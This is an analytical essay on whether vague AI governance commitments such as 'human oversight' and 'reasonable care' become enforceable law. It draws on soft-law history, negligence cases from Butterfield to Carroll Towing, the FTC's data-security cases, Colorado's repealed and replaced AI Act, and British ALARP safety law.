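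Investors got stronger protection over the same period. Shaffer and Pollack report that the United States alone has signed more than forty binding bilateral treaties protecting investors since the early 1980s. Governments were thus willing to make binding law about multinational companies when powerful states wanted it.

### Whether the declarations were to blame

Defenders of soft law can reply that the lack of a treaty doesn't show that a declaration prevented one. This reply is convincing for the Forest Principles of 1992. Governments were already divided over sovereignty and money, and they issued the principles because they had failed to agree on a convention. The corporate code is even weaker evidence for Floridi's argument, since governments never adopted it and it could hardly have satisfied anyone's demand for rules. Its failure mainly shows that a conflict of interests can stop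 soft law as well as hard law.

The reply is less convincing for the years after 1992. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argued in *Hostage to Norms* (2005) that governments deliberately created the UN Forum on Forests without the power to make policy. In his account, they didn't want a forest treaty but felt obliged to be seen cooperating on the environment. If he is right, the forum gave reluctant governments something to offer in place of a treaty. But many governments would probably have refused a treaty even if the forum had not existed, and some environmental groups also opposed one because they expected it to be weak.

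European car emissions offer better evidence of delay, because a voluntary promise from the industry led lawmakers to hold back a rule for about a decade. In 1998 the European car makers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission accepted the promise and said it would propose a law if the industry failed. By 2007 the industry was clearly going to miss the target, so the Commission proposed binding limits, which the EU adopted in 2009.

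The promise also led to a law, as Floridi's indicators would suggest, since it had a deadline, a named group of companies, yearly monitoring and a threat of legislation. It was also precise enough for the Commission to compare the yearly average with 140 grams and announce that the industry was failing. If the car makers had promised only to keep emissions "under appropriate control", they could have claimed success every year, and the Commission would have found it much harder to decide when to stop waiting and legislate.

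## The case that courts and regulators decide the outcome, and what divides the three views

The car makers' promise contained a number, but the number mattered because the European Commission could propose a law when the industry missed it. This suggests a third view, that institutions matter more than wording. On this view, whether a vague commitment becomes enforceable depends mainly on who may interpret it, who has to prove what, and whether anybody brings a case.

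Suppose two countries pass the same one-line law: "A bank must keep its lending software under human oversight." In one country, a refused borrower has to prove in court that nobody oversaw the software, and she pays the bank's legal costs if she loses. She can't see the bank's records, so she doesn't sue, and ten years later the law means no more than it did at the start. In the other country, a regulator can demand the records, and the bank has to prove that its clerk was reviewing refusals. If the clerk confirms three hundred an hour without opening the files, the bank fails its first inspection.

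A court can only decide the cases that reach it, and a bank that expects to lose can settle with the borrower before the judge rules. A regulator with four employees may not inspect anyone. The institutional view therefore predicts that the same phrase will become an enforceable rule in some countries and have no force in others.

### Burri on how AI ethics became law

After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the legal scholar Thomas Burri argued that domestic lawmakers had absorbed loose ethical principles written by engineers' associations, researchers, companies and campaign groups. They did so without waiting for a treaty, whereas in the textbook account states agree on international law and then apply it at home. For example, the proposal required developers to examine their training data for possible bias, and several ethics codes already contained warnings against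 bias. Burri found similar precursors for the proposal's duties on transparency and robustness. He found none for the duty to run a full risk management system, because ethics codes seldom deal with procedure.

Burri concluded that international law had played no active part in regulating AI. He expected national legislators to fix the content of the rules before states agreed on a treaty, which could then only repeat it. The timing has roughly matched his expectation, since the Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention as the only binding international treaty on the subject.

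"Bystander" goes too far, though. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both use the OECD's definition of an AI system. A non-binding international text thus shaped both, although it defined what they cover, not what anyone must do.

Burri also noticed that much of the vagueness remained in the proposed law. The proposal required developers to reduce risks until they were "judged acceptable" and left that judgement largely to the developers. He called these duties soft, even though they were part of a binding regulation. But he added that a court might reject a developer's judgement after somebody had been harmed, and he left open whether private individuals could sue.

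### When a regulator should move from principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, begin mostly with deliberately vague principles. A principle might require such systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for named dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The paper recommends starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers know more than regulators do.

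How specific a requirement should be depends on whether anyone knows which behaviour reduces the risk. Schuett and colleagues applied this test to nine safety practices. They thought regulators could already list the information that developers must report about their models. They would keep requirements for checking training data general, because nobody yet knows all the ways a dataset can be dangerous.

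They don't trust companies to interpret the principles alone, because a developer's interests differ from the public's. Regulators would need the power to correct a company's practices and access to information, for instance through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent evaluators would also test the models. Governments would meanwhile hire people who could judge all this, and would write more specific rules as best practices emerged.

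Schuett and colleagues would prefer rules from the start if adequate safety measures existed, policymakers could put them into words, people outside the companies could improve them equally well, and legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions mostly did not hold. They also assume that a handful of rich developers can cope with uncertain law. A small clinic that uses AI to read scans can't cope nearly as well, so their reasoning gives clinics a stronger claim to early rules than it gives developers.

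Regulation can also become less precise over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. From the 1990s they moved towards principles, because the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

The plan's weak point is its reliance on the regulator. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they could write detailed rules. If a government puts the principle into law but never hires the staff to judge those practices, each developer will in effect decide what its own duty means.

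Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that legislatures and agencies can turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough. They don't want to leave the job to industry standards bodies either, because many of the choices are about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, which can be as loose as a "reasonably low" accident rate for driverless cars. Companies must then buy supervision from private regulators, which the government licenses and audits against that outcome. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that the scheme could cover. A company that picks its own regulator will be tempted to pick a lenient one, so the scheme depends on a government that can recognise lenient regulators and take away their licences.

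### Four questions that divide the views

The institutional view overlaps with the other two. Its supporters agree with the hopeful view that a vague phrase can become enforceable, but point out that a legislature could write "reasonable oversight" into a statute without an earlier declaration. They agree with Floridi that declarations achieve little alone, but don't expect the twentieth declaration to do more harm than the first. The table shows what evidence would favour each view on the four main points of dispute.

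| Question | Would favour the hopeful view | Would favour Floridi's view | Would favour the institutional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone enforce an undefined term? | Governments return to the phrase and define it together before enforcement starts | Judges and regulators decline to apply the phrase, or apply it only in extreme cases | Judges and regulators apply it undefined, and their decisions become the definition |
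| Does a phrase agreed between states carry over into binding law? | Drafters copy the phrase and name the declaration as their source | The phrase stays in declarations, or enters law without a real duty | The phrase enters law by many routes, and its origin makes no difference to enforcement |
| Does signing create pressure for rules or use it up? | Legislators cite the declaration to get a bill passed | Ministers cite the declaration to turn a bill down | Signing has an effect only where courts, unions or newspapers can use it |
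| Can "human oversight" be given a test? | States or standards bodies agree on one that inspectors can apply | Every proposed test checks only paperwork, or remains in dispute | Separate tests grow out of cases, one for lending and another for drug pumps |

Legislators have passed binding rules without first defining key terms, though such rules are harder to enforce than to pass. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 binding instruments that bear on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Fifteen of them impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the non-binding texts do define it. Governments thus tend to be precise where precision constrains them least.

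Grammar may be part of why vague commitments are hard to enforce. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, analysed 47 international texts on AI, mostly soft law, and found that drafters often turn verbs into nouns. Changing "a clerk must oversee the software" to "human oversight must be ensured", for example, removes any mention of who is responsible. Qiu and Cheng argue that such nouns create superficial agreement and make the texts harder to enforce. That is plausible, but they studied only wording and did not examine how courts applied any of the texts.

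Phrases spread between governments. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reports that national AI strategies mention principles such as explainability and reliability notably more often after 2020. But a strategy is usually only a plan, so these phrases are spreading within soft law. Even a statute that contains such a phrase may attach only a weak duty to it, such as a duty to "endeavour".

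It is harder to settle whether signing a commitment uses up the pressure for rules, because a substitute for law sometimes works. *Soft law 2.0*, a paper on AI soft law from Arizona State University researchers, gives the example of video game publishers, who created an age-rating system to keep the government out of their industry. If the ratings satisfied most parents, the publishers removed the demand for a statute by meeting it. Floridi's argument also requires that the voluntary scheme achieved less than a law would have.

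To evaluate a test of human oversight, a researcher could give two inspectors the same week of records from the same bank and see whether they reach the same verdict. Agreement would not be enough, since both might only check that a clerk had signed each refusal. The researcher would also have to plant some wrongly refused applications and check whether banks that pass the inspection catch more of them than banks that fail.

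### Why a law that follows a declaration may not result from it

The evidence on these questions is usually that governments signed a declaration and a law followed. But the law might have passed without the declaration. A scandal could have prompted both, or a government already planning the law could have promoted the declaration to prepare other countries for it.

The AI Act shows how hard it is to tell whether soft law leads to binding rules. In 2017 the European Parliament pressed the Commission to propose legislation. In 2018 the Commission announced that it wanted an appropriate legal as well as ethical framework, and it then appointed the experts who wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines. Pasqua treats these guidelines as a source of the Act, and they look like soft law that hardened. But because the push for legislation came first, they may have influenced what the Act required without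 making the EU any more likely to pass it.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. According to the paper, such lists may look alike because governments copied each other, faced the same administrative problems, or had few words to choose from. To establish copying, a researcher needs evidence of contact, such as a borrowed template or an official's account of the decision. The same caution applies to "human oversight", since English has a limited number of ways to describe a person supervising a machine.

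Writers also tend to start from the successes. Suppose governments issue 100 declarations on AI in a decade and pass five AI laws. Almost any law passed in that decade will come after some declaration, so a writer who works backwards from the five laws will find that a declaration preceded every one. The record looks much weaker if the writer starts with the 100 declarations. Even then, a fair test needs a comparison group. If 8 of 40 subjects with a declaration get a law within ten years, and so do 8 of 40 similar subjects without one, the declarations made no visible difference.

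Such comparison groups are hard to find. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) reported initial findings from a set of soft-law case studies in which nearly all the soft agreements were linked in some way to binding law. In those cases soft law supplemented hard law rather than replacing it, which counts somewhat against Floridi's view. These links also make it difficult to tell what the soft agreements themselves achieved.

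### What researchers have counted

The best-known count of AI soft law is a database of 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, which Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University released in 2021. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 90 per cent of the programmes date from the last three of those years, and that about 30 per cent publicly mention a mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. Staff training and internal committees count as mechanisms, so the share with anything like a penalty is probably much smaller. The database stops before most AI laws existed and doesn't record which programmes later became binding.

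A smaller study, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), gathered 100 AI principles from 29 countries but found attempts to implement them in only 14. Those attempts included guidelines and software tools, so a country among the 14 might not have made any of its principles law.

More recent counts do separate binding texts from the rest. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) lists 734 AI policy initiatives up to 2024, of which 12 are laws and 12 are binding agreements, together about 3 per cent. Only three comprehensive AI laws were in force by January 2025, in the EU, China and Peru. The newest count, by Schwab and colleagues, runs to July 2026 and covers 101 instruments in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Of the relevant provisions, 22 per cent are in binding law.

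The 3 and 22 per cent figures count different things, so they don't show a rise. The Igarapé Institute counted whole initiatives, including hundreds of government programmes, while Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions on four subjects, such as incident reporting. Neither figure measures how often declarations become law. If five laws each took their wording from a different set of ten declarations, fifty declarations would have carried over into law, but the count would include only five binding texts.

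Schwab and colleagues' figures on enforcement are more useful for the institutional view. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 56 per cent don't mention any way of detecting a breach. Most of the rest leave the regulated organisation to monitor itself or don't name a monitor. By their percentages, only about eight of the 127 name an outside monitor. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence.

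As written, most of these provisions lack the enforcement mechanisms that the institutional view considers decisive. But Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require, not what officials do, and they deliberately excluded court decisions, so their figures would not show whether a judge had given a provision a specific meaning. To find out how often vague commitments become enforceable, researchers would have to trace every commitment in the AI declarations of a single year, such as 2019, through later statutes, regulators' decisions and court judgments, including the commitments that never did.

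## How courts gave "reasonable" a meaning

Judges held people to a "reasonable" standard without the first step of hardening, in which governments declare that everyone should behave reasonably. English courts were already using the word in accident cases by 1809. In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, decided that year, a man had ridden fast along a street in Derby and hit a pole that a householder had put across part of the road. The judge told the jury that the householder should win if a rider using "reasonable and ordinary care" could have noticed the pole in time to keep clear of it. He did not tell them how fast a careful person rides, but they found for the householder.

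### The reasonable person

Judges still had to decide whose idea of care counted. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself. People warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks, but he had insured his stock, and when advised to take the stack down he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

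The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to show the caution of a prudent man, and they found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that ordinary prudence was "too uncertain to afford any criterion" and that the jury should have asked only whether he had honestly followed his own best judgment. They had some authority for this, since one judge had said in an earlier case that he could not estimate how much care a prudent man should take. The lawyers also said that courts had recently abandoned the prudent-man rule for people who accept bills of exchange, a kind of tradable promise to pay.

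Chief Justice Tindal replied that Menlove's own standard was vaguer. He said individual judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always managed to apply the standard of a prudent man. The court refused a new trial.

Courts have since compared defendants with an imaginary "reasonable person", adjusting the comparison case by case. They compare a child with other children of the same age, but in 1971 the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though she was doing her best. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was closer to Menlove's standard than to Tindal's, because it largely left developers to judge whether their remaining risks were acceptable.

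Judges have also tried to turn the standard into a rule. In 1927 the US Supreme Court decided the case of Goodman, a driver killed by a train at a crossing. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later the Court heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver who couldn't see the track because parked railway cars blocked his view. Justice Cardozo pointed out that if Pokora had got out to look, a train could have arrived while he was walking back to his truck. The Court limited Holmes's rule and let a jury decide whether Pokora had been reasonably careful. Courts have now decided many cases about what is "reasonable", but even the Supreme Court could not reduce the word to a fixed procedure for one kind of accident.

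### Custom as a defence

A defendant who can't use his own judgment as a defense may argue that he followed common practice. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The Weather Bureau had broadcast a warning, and a careful master who heard it would have taken shelter, but neither tug had a working radio. Their owner could point out that few tug companies supplied radios to their crews.

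The federal appeals court in New York ruled against the owner in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and could save a ship. Hand also noted that the industry had no settled custom, since some tugs carried radios and others did not. He therefore did not need the remark about a whole industry to decide the case, but later courts adopted it. They treat custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive.

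Medicine is a partial exception, because American courts have usually let the profession's own practice define proper care. Courts do not defer to banks in this way in negligence cases. If every bank in a country let its clerks confirm loan refusals without opening the files, a judge could still find them all careless.

### The Carroll Towing formula

In a case about another sunken vessel, Hand gave the best-known account of what judges should weigh. In January 1944 the crew of a tug rearranged some mooring lines in New York harbour, and a barge called the Anna C broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. It sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for having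 nobody on board.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if the accident happens (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Suppose a warehouse has a 1 per cent chance of a fire each year, and a fire would cause $500,000 of damage to the neighbours. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 a year. An owner who doesn't install a sprinkler system that would prevent the fire is negligent if the system costs $3,000 a year, but not if it costs $8,000.

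This calculation assumes that the sprinklers eliminate the risk. If they only halved it, they would prevent an expected loss of $2,500 a year, and the owner would not have to spend $3,000 on them. A court that applies the formula properly therefore compares the cost of each precaution with the expected loss it prevents.

Hand decided the Anna C case without putting a number on any of the three quantities. He observed that the wartime harbour was crowded, that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, and that January days are short. He concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours and so had to bear part of the loss.

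Courts have rarely put numbers into the formula since. Hand himself wrote in 1949 that the likelihood and gravity of harm can hardly ever be measured. In 1987 Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of the formula, heard the appeal of a hotel guest whom an intruder had attacked in her room. He remarked that the parties had not given the jury the figures needed to apply the formula, and that parties ordinarily don't. Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt reviewed American states' standard jury instructions on negligence in 2002 and found that they generally ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning any comparison of costs and risks.

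The formula is therefore less decisive than it looks, because two inspectors who agreed on it could still reach opposite verdicts if one put the chance of a fire at 1 per cent and the other at 0.5 per cent. But it defines what the two sides have to argue about, and a company that could have prevented a large loss for very little money will lose on almost any estimate. British safety law uses a similar comparison to interpret the phrase "reasonably practicable".

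### The Federal Trade Commission's data security cases

A regulator can give a vague word meaning in much the same way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. In 1994 Congress limited the word to practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practices' benefits do not outweigh. Although the FTC had issued no general rule on what data protection the ban required, from 2005 it used the ban against companies that protected customers' data badly, and nearly all of them settled.

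Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham contested the allegations, arguing that nobody had told it what standard of security the law required.

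In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the case go ahead. The judges held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice that its conduct might be illegal, but not to a detailed rule in advance. Companies could tell from the statute that a court would weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security, which is close to Hand's comparison. The FTC had also published a guide for businesses and its complaints against other companies. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but Wyndham's did not look like one, especially after the second break-in. Wyndham settled that December, so no court ever decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

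LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, had more success. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with details of about 9,300 people. The FTC found the company's security unfair and ordered it to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the order as too vague to enforce. The judges imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of disobeying the order, and experts disagreeing in court over whether a reasonable programme included a certain safeguard. The trial judge would have to decide what the order required before deciding whether LabMD had broken it, and repeated disputes would leave the judge managing the company's computers.

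The two rulings are compatible because they concern different parts of enforcement. Wyndham's judges asked whether a regulator could bring a case over a company's past conduct under a general standard. LabMD's judges assumed, without deciding, that the company's past conduct had been unfair, and asked what an order governing future conduct must contain. Disobeying such an order could cost a company more than $40,000 a day, so it has to be able to tell whether it is complying.

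A magistrate can fine the noisy tenant under a by-law requiring "reasonable quiet" because he played the drums at two in the morning. But if she then orders him to be reasonably quiet in future, she has only repeated the by-law. An order forbidding the drums after eleven would give him a rule he can follow and an inspector can check. The Atlanta judges similarly said that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

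Experts can disagree in a trial about past conduct, just as the Atlanta court feared they would over an order, but the trial judge has to settle the disagreement only once, on known facts. The FTC responded to the ruling by writing more specific orders, which from 2019 required measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. By the same reasoning, a regulator could use a bare duty of "human oversight" to punish a bank that let software refuse loans with nobody watching. But to make the bank change its practices, the regulator would have to specify what its clerks must do.

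### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's legislature tried to apply the "reasonable care" standard to AI in its AI Act of May 2024. The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, health care and similar matters. Developers' main duty, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), was to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Organisations that used the systems had a similar duty. The act did not define reasonable care, but if a company carried out the act's more specific duties, such as yearly impact assessments, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

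The duty never applied to anyone. Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session. Legislators then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 (EPIC, 2026; Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. Its lawyers called the act "unconstitutionally vague" and said that it "invites arbitrary enforcement" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). They said the legislature had failed to define several terms, including "reasonable care".

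This was Menlove's argument again, now based on the US Constitution. American courts have generally tolerated vague terms in civil laws about business, as they did in Wyndham's case, but they demand more precision where a law may restrict speech. That may be one reason xAI also argued that the act would force it to change its chatbot's output. Colorado could have answered that judges have applied "reasonable care" for two centuries, but that answer would have been weaker for the whole phrase, because judges had decided many cases about haystacks and barges and hardly any about what a careful developer does to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

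No judge ruled on the argument. The attorney general agreed with xAI to hold off on enforcement, and in late April a magistrate judge approved their joint motion, according to HR Dive (2026). On 1 May legislators introduced a replacement bill, which passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the 2024 act "never implemented". As of early December 2026, the replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

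The repeal is therefore weak evidence that "reasonable care" is unenforceable. Vagueness was also only one of several complaints about the act. When Polis signed the 2024 act, he objected to its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and the legislature removed the specific duties together with the vague one. The US Justice Department, which joined xAI's suit, claimed that the act would compel companies to discriminate, not that it was vague. The episode does show that opponents can get rid of a vague duty before it acquires a meaning. Colorado's duty lasted two years on paper, whereas English and American judges took 138 years to get from the pole in Derby to Hand's formula.

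### The terms that replaced it

The new act also contains vague terms, but its drafters defined more of them. A person who loses a job, a loan or a similar opportunity after software has materially influenced the decision can ask for "meaningful human review". *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and "not default to the system output".

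Companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so here "reasonable" limits the duty. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows how a regulator can give such a phrase a meaning before any case arises. Under the draft, a company deciding whether a method of checking a customer's identity is commercially reasonable must consider, among other things, the sensitivity of the data, the harm that improper access could cause and the cost of the check. These are roughly Hand's factors without the numbers. The draft adds that a method in line with prevailing industry standards "likely satisfies" the requirement, which gives custom more weight than Hand gave it.

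The August draft requires a human reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and decision software may not assist in the review. Businesses objected to this level of detail. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. His summary omits the reviewer's statutory duties to consider the evidence and not to default to the software's output.

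Crenshaw also complained of too little detail. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and he wanted the office to define those words and put its policy into the rules. The two complaints are consistent, because a company benefits when rules are precise about when it is safe from prosecution but vague about what it has to do.

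Crenshaw also objects to how the revised October draft handles proof. By his account, it presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and then decided the same way. A lender can rebut this by showing, for instance, that a loan officer independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption catches careful officers who happen to agree with an accurate program. The criticism is fair, but without some such presumption the attorney general would have to prove what the officer was thinking, and the lender has the records.

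Enforcement may still be slow to start. The April court order also covers any law that replaces the 2024 act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so before suing.

Only the attorney general can sue under the new act. Vaughan could take Menlove to court himself, and over two centuries many thousands of injured people did the same, which gave judges a steady supply of cases in which to work out what "reasonable" meant. A Coloradan who gets no proper review can only complain to the attorney general, although she keeps her rights under older laws, including those against discrimination. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming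 the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies will keep using AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care.

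## How "as low as reasonably practicable" became a working test

Colorado dropped its duty of reasonable care before a court could interpret it. A similarly vague phrase, "reasonably practicable", has been part of British mine safety law since at least 1911, and judges and inspectors have had time to turn it into a test. Engineers know the phrase from "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a duty to reduce a risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

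### A death in a coal mine

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage used by miners. If a road was not secure and somebody was hurt, the owner could avoid paying damages only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The Act did not define "reasonably practicable", and the phrase did not come from an earlier declaration.

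Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, was walking along one of these roads when a mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The side had a hidden defect and no artificial support. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, argued that the side had seemed strong and firm. It also said that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much.

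The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1949 because the Board had to support only the roads that needed it. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a legal charity's summary of the case, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half the roads already had supports. The Board had to prove that support was not reasonably practicable, but had no calculation to show the court.

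Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, an owner must weigh a risk, before any accident happens, against the "sacrifice" in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The test can therefore require a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents, unlike Hand's formula in the Carroll Towing case two years earlier.

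Two lawyers, Elliott and Appleby, point out that Asquith never applied his own test, because the court had too little evidence about the risk or the sacrifice. They also note that not all senior judges adopted it. In 1954 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Marshall v Gotham*, another case about a mine. None of the judges used the words "gross disproportion" as their own test, and Lord Oaksey asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". The difference matters when the sacrifice a precaution requires is somewhat greater than its benefit.

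### The burden of proof under the 1974 Act

By the 1970s British workplaces had to follow a mass of detailed safety rules. A committee chaired by Lord Robens, a former head of the National Coal Board, concluded in 1972 that there was too much such law. Parliament responded with the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act extended the duty that had applied to mine roads in 1911, in much the same words, to offices, farms and nuclear power stations.

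Breaking this duty is a crime. Elliott and Appleby report that the only penalty was originally an unlimited fine, but since a change in the law in 2009 courts can also send individuals to prison for up to two years. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

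That is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. In 2002 a convicted employer argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal upheld the section, partly because an employer should know which precautions he considered and why he rejected them.

If a law on human oversight had a similar clause, a bank that had never studied how quickly a clerk can properly review loan refusals would be in the same position as the Coal Board.

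Elliott and Appleby credit the Act with much of the fall in deaths at work, from more than 650 a year when it became law to fewer than 200 when they wrote. They accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Mining and heavy industry shrank over the same period, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the Act, let alone to this one phrase.

### The limits of tolerable risk

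Asquith's test compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, but it doesn't settle whether some risks are unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them. That question came up at the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, the inquiry's leader, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did so in 1988 in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992.

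*Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the approach to all the industries HSE regulated. It divides risks into three regions, with figures given as one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Annual risk of death | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable, whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances |
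| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, so HSE would not usually ask for more |

HSE also proposed a limit for large accidents at major industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency were more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

Meeting these numerical limits is not enough to comply with the law. Even in the lowest region, an employer has to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable, so a building firm that met the limit for workers could still break the law by leaving out a cheap guard rail. HSE itself remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers. The limits are also HSE policy rather than law, and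 HSE describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

### How inspectors decide

*ALARP "at a glance"*, an HSE guide for its staff, says that in most situations inspectors compare an employer's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in that kind of case. Inspectors seldom calculate anything. HSE settles these standards in discussions with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. The standards appear in official codes and guidance, and sometimes in technical standards or an industry's own guidance.

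Suppose good practice requires a guard over a machine's moving parts. An inspector can check for the guard without estimating anyone's chance of losing a finger. The employer must fit it even if workers use the machine for only ten minutes a day. An employer who prefers another device has to show that it controls the risk at least as well.

HSE does not make a stricter precaution compulsory just because a few firms adopt it, and inspectors shouldn't enforce it until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. But an employer can't rely on an old standard forever, because better technology or new knowledge about a danger may make it inadequate.

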